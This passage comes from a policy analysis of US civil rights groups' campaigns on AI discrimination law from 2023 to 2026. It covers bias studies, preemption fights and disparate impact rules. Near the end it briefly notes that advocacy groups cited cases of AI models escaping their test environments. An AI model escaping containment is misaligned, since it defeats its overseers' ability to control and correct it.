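None of the four had become law when that Congress ended in January 2025. Color of Change's 2024 agenda still asked for three of them by name, and for a general privacy law with civil rights protections in place of the lapsed privacy bill.

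### The evidence on hospitals

Robinson's footnotes lead mostly to news articles, advocacy pages and government releases. The strength of his case depends on the research behind them.

He described two studies of hospital algorithms, but both descriptions appear to fit one 2019 paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. The researchers examined a commercial program that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated high costs as a sign of need. Black patients had less access to care, so they tended to cost less than equally sick white patients and get lower scores.

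The researchers compared patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker than the white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This is strong evidence for the first step of Robinson's argument, since unequal treatment in the past led directly to unequal scores. Researchers call the problem label bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that it occurs when a program predicts a poor substitute for the thing that matters. The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical center and may not apply elsewhere, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. But Obermeyer and colleagues described the program as typical of the industry and said that such tools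 affected millions of patients.

The case is also a reason for Congress to require the audits in the Black Tech Agenda rather than explanations alone. Robinson put "explainability" at the center of his framework, but an accurate explanation that the program predicted costs might have sounded harmless. The researchers found the bias by checking the program's scores against patients' health.

### The evidence on mortgages

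Robinson also wrote that an AI-based mortgage system had charged Black and Hispanic borrowers higher rates than white borrowers, and that online and in-person lending showed similar biases. He was probably referring to *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019), which covered many lenders rather than a single system.

Discrimination in interest rates is hard to show because a lender can say that the borrower who paid more was a bigger risk. Bartlett and colleagues avoided this problem by studying loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that guarantee many US mortgages. The companies take on the risk of default and charge the lender a fee that depends only on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both, a difference in their rates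 cannot reflect a difference in credit risk.

In the 2019 working paper, Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing. The gaps were smaller with lenders that relied mainly on algorithms, at 5.3 and 2.0 basis points. On a $300,000 home purchase loan, the gap comes to about $237 a year across all lenders and $159 with an algorithmic one.

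Face-to-face lenders also rejected Black and Latino applicants about 6 percent more often than similar applicants from other groups, while algorithmic lenders showed no discrimination in approvals. Bartlett and colleagues called these results preliminary because they had to estimate some of the information lenders use to approve loans.

Algorithmic lenders' advantage on price shrank in the journal version. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found that these lenders' price disparities were similar to other lenders' on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and smaller on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves many borrowers with small down payments. The estimate of the annual cost to minority borrowers also fell, from $765 million to just over $450 million.

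Algorithmic lenders did about as well as human lenders on price, or somewhat better. Robinson's remark about similar biases fits the 2022 result for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but he left out the findings that favored algorithms.

The working paper also complicates his point about incentives. A lender that rejects a good applicant loses money, so the profit motive discourages discrimination in approvals. But a lender can profit by charging more to people who are less likely to shop around, and Bartlett and colleagues suggested this might explain the gap in rates. If they are right, the case for regulation is stronger for rates than for approvals.

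Several of Robinson's other figures concern discrimination in general. He cited an investigation of mortgage denials, homeownership gaps in New York and nationwide, and an estimate that nearly 10 percent of banks would get a "needs to improve" rating on a new lending test. Software could reproduce such discrimination, but these figures do not show that AI caused it or made it worse.

### Objections at the forums

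Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attended the fifth forum, on elections. She told Miller that existing regulations had not disappeared when AI came along. In voter intimidation, for example, she said that a bad actor breaks the law and AI is only the tool.

At the same forum, Hewitt cited two activists who made 85,000 robocalls in 2020, largely to Black Americans, to scare them out of voting by mail. He said AI could have helped the callers target Black voters more precisely and clone a trusted person's voice. The example partly supports Huddleston, because the callers lost in court under the Voting Rights Act. But Hewitt also wanted developers to test AI tools before and after deployment, and lawsuits cannot replace that testing. Huddleston's argument also applies poorly to the hospital program, where the harm came from a bad choice of what to predict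 and involved no bad actor.

Daniel Castro represented the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, at the sixth forum. ITIF feared that liability would discourage innovation and wanted Congress to amend Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Castro argued that generative AI resembles a search engine because it builds its results from other people's information. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project replied in a written statement that generative AI creates content rather than just hosting it. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said most participants agreed that whoever is best placed to prevent a harm should be liable for it. This dispute mainly concerned the output of chatbots and similar systems, so it has little bearing on a bank's pricing formula.

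Zachary Lipton of Abridge, a medical AI company, wanted separate rules for each application and warned against the "curse of generality". The two studies partly support this view. The hospital needed a better measure of illness and the mortgage question depends on what counts as credit risk, so no single technical standard would settle both. But the researchers used much the same method in both, comparing people of different races who had the same score or the same credit risk. A general law could require that comparison and leave the details to each sector's regulator.

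### The senators' roadmap

In late November 2023, Schumer said that legislation was months away. On May 15, 2024, he and his three colleagues instead presented a 31-page roadmap, which mostly encourages Senate committees to consider various bills. They also backed spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI innovation.

On civil rights, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group said that existing laws should apply to AI "consistently and effectively". They asked committees to look for gaps and, if needed, write "case-by-case requirements" for high-risk uses. This is fairly close to Huddleston's position. The senators acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact" and encouraged committees to explore how AI may affect parts of the population differently, "both positively and negatively". They also asked committees to consider whether new liability standards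 were needed. They supported a comprehensive privacy law but did not list discrimination among the issues it should address.

Robinson said the report showed that Schumer was "not taking AI seriously", Roll Call reported. Wiley called the report "scant on details". In a statement from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Hewitt said it was "completely devoid of substantive recommendations" on civil rights, and his organization noted that it did not address AI in policing or immigration enforcement. An expert quoted by Tech Policy Press criticized the senators for not building on the Blueprint, the executive order or OMB's guidance. Robinson had asked Congress in November to build on the order.

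BSA, a software trade group, was more favorable and welcomed the focus on innovation. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, shared some of the critics' concerns but thought the forums had usefully educated senators. Schumer said the roadmap was meant to "supplement, not supplant" the work of the committees. That describes the document reasonably well, but it does not explain why the legislation he had expected within months had not appeared.

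On May 20, EPIC (2024), a privacy group, and 52 other organizations and advocates released a "shadow report". Color of Change is one of its 13 named contributors, and *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*, in Tech Policy Press, lists Eledroos among the authors. The listing is evidence that he helped draft the report, but it does not show which parts he wrote. The Leadership Conference is neither a contributor nor a signer.

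In Friends of the Earth's report *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), the groups argued that the forums had delayed action and favored industry. They collected 206 sources on harms from AI and asked for enforceable law. They also argued that trusting companies to regulate themselves was dangerous because companies had been slow to account for harm to Black communities.

### The AI Civil Rights Act

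The AI Civil Rights Act is the bill that best matches the coalition's demands. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts first introduced it in 2024, according to the San Antonio Observer, and he and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York reintroduced it on December 2, 2025. Booker, Warren and Jayapal, who had endorsed the Black Tech Agenda, were among its leading supporters, as Government Executive reported in *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill* (2025).

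The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* covers algorithms that make or inform decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care, policing and other important matters. It would bar developers and users of these algorithms from causing a disparate impact unless the practice was necessary and no less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. A program like the one in the hospital study would probably fail this test if a direct measure of illness worked as well as costs.

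Before releasing an algorithm, a developer would have to assess whether it could plausibly cause harm. If so, the developer would have to hire an independent auditor with no financial stake in the company. If not, the developer would have to send its reasons to the Federal Trade Commission. The initial assessment leaves much to the company's own judgment, which is what Color of Change distrusts about voluntary audits, but under this process a regulator would see the company's reasoning.

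The bill also provides for public notice, human alternatives and assessments after deployment. The Federal Trade Commission and the states could enforce it, and individuals could sue. It would set minimum protections that states could strengthen, as Whitford (2025) noted in *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch*. But it regulates predictive policing, which Color of Change wants banned. And because it defines a "deployer" as someone using an algorithm for a commercial act, it seems to cover police software mainly by regulating the companies that make it.

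Color of Change endorsed the 2025 AI Civil Rights Act. In *Senator Markey's AI Civil Rights Act Endorser Quotes*, published by the senator's office, Portia Allen-Kyle, then Color of Change's interim executive director, praised the bill for requiring intervention before companies deploy their systems. Other endorsers include EPIC, UnidosUS, the National Action Network and Common Sense Media. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law describes itself as the bill's champion. There is no sign that Color of Change helped write the bill.

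Neither version has left committee. The bill trackers wtfvote.us and Legisletter list no action on either bill after December 2, 2025, when the Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee and the House bill went to the Energy and Commerce and Oversight committees. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

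## Defending state AI laws and disparate impact liability, 2025–2026

After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, the coalition had little prospect of winning new federal rules and worked mainly to keep existing protections in state AI laws and older federal rules on disparate impact.

### The ten-year freeze

On May 22, 2025, the House passed H.R. 1, Trump's tax and spending bill. One clause would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The Senate Commerce Committee then tied the freeze to federal broadband money, so that states taking the money could not regulate AI.

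On June 12, 60 groups, including Color of Change, asked the Senate to remove the moratorium clause entirely. Their letter, led by the Leadership Conference (Axios, *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium*), listed laws that states might no longer be able to enforce, such as testing requirements for facial recognition in Colorado, Washington and Virginia. The signers also feared that the moratorium would reach ordinary civil rights and consumer laws whenever software made the decision, because the term "automated decision systems" could describe almost any computer program.

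The Senate removed the freeze on state AI laws on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress in May to oppose it. In late June, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the clause. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then abandoned a compromise for a five-year freeze and sponsored the amendment that removed the clause. Republican senators were probably influenced more by their own governors than by a letter from civil rights groups.

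The vote count also overstates opposition to the freeze, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted with the majority once it was clear he had lost. Supporters of preemption tried again within months.

### Color of Change and the AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan to speed up the industry's growth. Its proposals included withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome AI rules. Color of Change (2025) joined more than 80 organizations in calling for a "People's AI Action Plan" instead. In the group's own statement, Portia Allen-Kyle asked Congress for mandatory bias audits, real penalties for discriminatory AI, and a say for communities over data centers and other technology infrastructure built near them.

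Allen-Kyle also gave two figures without a source. The first was that facial recognition leads to wrongful arrests of Black people at five times the rate for white people. Calculating that rate would require knowing the number of wrongful arrests, including those that never came to light. In the June letter, the Leadership Conference cited an Innocence Project figure that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified were Black, but seven cases are too few to support a fivefold rate. The letter also cites federal tests from 2019 in which facial recognition algorithms produced more false matches for Black and East Asian people than for white people. These tests support Allen-Kyle's general point but not the fivefold figure, because they measured matching errors rather than arrests.

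The second figure, Allen-Kyle's claim that lending algorithms "reject 80% of qualified Black applicants", is almost certainly a misquotation. In 2021 The Markup, a nonprofit news organization, found that mortgage lenders were 80 percent *more likely* to reject Black applicants than similar white ones. At that rate, a lender that rejected 10 of every 100 white applicants would reject 18 of every 100 similar Black applicants, not 80. The Markup also examined lenders' final decisions, which may have involved people as well as software. The mortgage researchers whose work Robinson appeared to cite in 2023 had found no discrimination in approvals by algorithmic lenders. An opponent could easily use an error this large against a case that has better evidence.

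### The December 2025 order

In late 2025, some congressional leaders tried and failed to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defense bill. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most "onerous" ones. States on the list would lose some of their broadband money.

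Trump also told his advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state laws. He exempted state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI, but made no exception for civil rights. He criticized only one state law by name, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

Eight civil rights leaders replied in a joint statement published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. They included Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference, Derrick Johnson of the NAACP and Al Sharpton of the National Action Network. Color of Change did not sign. The statement misidentifies the order as 14179, the number of Trump's January 2025 order on AI.

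The eight leaders argued that only an act of Congress can preempt state law, and that Trump had implicitly admitted this by asking for legislation. This is slightly too narrow, because federal agencies can also preempt state law through rules Congress has authorized them to make. But a president cannot do it alone, and the agencies named in the order probably lack the authority. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, told the commission that it had no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

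Colorado weakened its AI law, the strongest in any state, even though preemption had failed in Washington. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had both sued over the law, but the state rewrote it before any court ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. It relies mainly on notice to the people affected, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not be the reason for the change, since Colorado politicians disagreed among themselves about the original law.

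### The cost of 50 sets of rules

Trump defended preemption on practical grounds, arguing that a company selling software nationwide may have to follow 50 different sets of rules and that this is hardest on start-ups, which have fewer lawyers. He added that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. Supporters of the 2025 freeze had made a similar case for a single federal standard.

The cost is real, but it does not justify the freeze, which would have suspended state laws without replacing them with a federal standard. The June 2025 signers made this objection, saying that people wrongly denied health care by an AI system, for example, would have no redress.

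The coalition has a harder time answering the objection to differing state rules when it proposes laws of its own. The AI Civil Rights Act would set a national minimum and let states go further, so a company could still face 50 sets of rules, though all would share the same basic duties. Whether that consistency is worth the remaining burden depends partly on how far states would go beyond the minimum, and on whether Congress would update a single national rule as technology changed.

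Trump also argued that Colorado's ban might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal ones. But making a model fairer can also make it more accurate. The Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* describes a lawsuit against SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants. Its algorithm did not properly count housing vouchers, which paid about 73 percent of the rent on average, so it treated voucher holders, who are disproportionately Black and Hispanic, as less able to pay than they were. SafeRent settled for almost $2.3 million.

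### What remains of disparate impact liability

The disparate impact test that plaintiffs used against SafeRent comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and two aptitude tests for the better jobs at a power plant, and it introduced the aptitude tests on the day that Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, took effect. The requirements were unrelated to the work and excluded far more Black than white applicants. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that they were illegal, whatever the company had intended. Congress wrote the disparate impact test into Title VII in 1991, as Chiraag Bains, a former Biden adviser, recounts in *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a report for the Leadership Conference.

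In April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the effect varies by field.

Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has stopped pursuing disparate impact cases. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion declaring the commission's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional. The opinion does not change Title VII, and private plaintiffs can still sue, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC also plans to withdraw the 1978 hiring guidelines, the source of the four-fifths threshold. The law firm Ogletree warned that employers would then lose a safe harbor for tests they had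 validated but would remain liable under Title VII.

In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed removing its disparate impact rules. No final rule appears to have followed. NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* notes the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. Tenants could therefore still bring these claims without the rules, but they would have less guidance on how to prove a case.

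The administration has changed disparate impact liability most in federally funded programs. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, and agency rules had long applied it to unintentional harm. The Justice Department (2025) ended that liability in its own rules on December 10, 2025, with immediate effect. The Department of Transportation did the same in June 2026, and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

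In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals may not sue to enforce the Title VI rules on disparate impact, so enforcement depended on the agencies that have now dropped those rules. The Justice Department's rules had covered police departments that receive its grants. Their loss is more serious for groups worried about police software because OMB had declined to attach its 2024 AI safeguards to grants.

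States can still act under their own laws and some federal ones. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts Attorney General that its AI had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers. Massachusetts relied partly on state law, so a broad federal ban on state AI rules could remove a remedy while federal agencies are ceasing to offer their own.

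### Proving intent when a model decides

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and was rejected each time, once within an hour. He sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because there was too little sign of intent, but let his disparate impact claim proceed. The ruling shows that a plaintiff can have too little evidence for an intentional discrimination claim but enough for a disparate impact claim. The judge has not decided whether the software discriminated.

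Mobley could describe what happened to him but not explain why. A model can learn from past hiring decisions to favor certain schools or addresses without anyone choosing to disadvantage Black applicants. If someone did make that choice, the evidence is probably in the vendor's code or internal records, which even the employer may not have seen. Former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows warned in *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues) that vendors are unlikely to reveal many details of their products. Law scholars at a Stanford event raised the more basic question "Where does intent reside?", according to Stanford Law School's *A Square Peg, a Round Hole, and the Future of Antidiscrimination Law*.

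A disparate impact claim starts from outcomes, which are easier to observe than intent. If the claim survives the early stages, the plaintiff can demand internal documents from the company. These sometimes reveal that a model used race, which would support a claim of intentional discrimination that the plaintiff could not have made before.

### The dispute over quotas

The administration's main objection is that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to hire by race. An employer whose software passes too few Black applicants can avoid a lawsuit by equalizing pass rates, even if the software is a good test. Justice Department lawyers argued that the EEOC's guidelines create this pressure and promote the discrimination they are supposed to prevent. The lawyers would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover hidden intent, with employers liable when a disparity strongly suggested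 deliberate discrimination, according to Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026).

The charge that disparate impact liability encourages quotas has some merit, because a numerical threshold gives employers a number to aim for, and adjusting results can be cheaper than defending a test in court. But the law lets an employer keep a necessary test if no fairer one would work as well, and since 1991 Title VII has prohibited adjusting test scores by race. The Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Conclusion* rejects the charge and says that the doctrine requires only "reasonable changes consistent with legitimate business needs".

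Representative Bobby Scott, a Democrat, reminded the EEOC that Congress had explicitly put disparate impact into Title VII (Scott, 2026). That is a good answer to the claim that agencies invented the test, but it does not settle the constitutional objection, since Congress cannot authorize what the Constitution forbids. Courts will have to decide that objection, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind them. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reported that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers. An employer that relied on it could still lose a private lawsuit.

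Disparate impact liability for AI depends heavily on what counts as an equally good alternative. The lender Upstart let an outside monitor examine the model it used for student loans. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at lower rates and proposed changes to reduce the gap. Upstart refused because the changes would make its predictions less accurate, though the monitor thought the loss was too small to matter in practice. The Justice Department says that people challenging a hiring practice must identify an alternative that is "equally effective". A company could keep a discriminatory model for a tiny gain in accuracy if courts read this strictly, while a looser reading would require them to decide how much accuracy a company should give up.

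### The July 2026 letter

On July 16, 2026, 30 groups, including Color of Change, put both issues to a House Democratic commission on AI. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026) sets out what they wanted in any comprehensive AI law:

- disparate impact liability for both the developers of AI systems and those who use them
- mandatory bias testing, including independent audits
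- privacy protections, including limits on collecting and keeping data
- enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, and a private right of action, meaning that harmed people could sue
- money for retraining and AI literacy
- no preemption of state laws

The groups argued that an intent standard would give companies a reason not to test their products, since a company that never looks for discrimination is hard to accuse of intending it. This is probably their best argument for writing disparate impact into an AI law.

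The main requests of 2021 and 2023 did not include help for workers. The signers now included the AFL-CIO, the public employees' union AFSCME and the teachers' union AFT, as well as Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group. The ACLU, the NAACP and Upturn did not sign, though all three had signed the 2025 letter against the freeze.

The joint letter lists housing, employment, credit, education, insurance, health care and public benefits as areas for audits. It does not list policing, though the groups mention predictive policing as an example of how AI can discriminate. The letter also omits the ban on predictive policing that Color of Change called for in its own 2024 agenda.

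### Congress at the end of 2026

Preemption returned in a narrower form in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (MLex, *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws*, 2026).

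DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that "development" in this draft means what a developer does before deployment. A state could probably still regulate an employer that uses hiring software, but a state law requiring the software's maker to test for bias before release would be at greater risk. The coalition wants developers to do this testing.

The two representatives narrowed the idea again in the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced models. It went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, ties the restriction to catastrophic risks. The bill preserves general laws, as well as rules for companies that use AI.

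On November 19 Trahan proposed going further by preserving any state law more protective than the bill. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would also leave stronger state laws in place, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). These proposals are close to what the coalition wants on preemption. But the FRONTIER Act deals with catastrophic risks, and preserving state discrimination laws would not help people in states without them.

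Democrats will take control of the House in January 2027 (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The July letter went to a Democratic commission, so its recipients will soon have more power to act on it. Trump can still veto what they pass, and bills that have not become law by January will have to be reintroduced.

Civil rights groups also opposed a plan to suspend existing protections in finance. A clause in a cryptocurrency bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, would let financial firms seek exemptions from the law for AI test projects. On September 14, 2026, nine groups wrote to Senate leaders, warning that a firm might get permission not to record the race of mortgage applicants, which would make discrimination very hard to detect (Common Cause and others, 2026). Under the clause, reports to Congress could not name the participating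 firms.

The groups also cited recent cases of AI models escaping their test environments. That argument is weaker, because the danger they described in lending does not depend on a model escaping, and a bank testing a loan model on customers faces a different problem from a laboratory trying to contain a model that can hack.

Color of Change did not sign the September letter. As of early December, the July letter appears to be its latest statement on federal AI policy.
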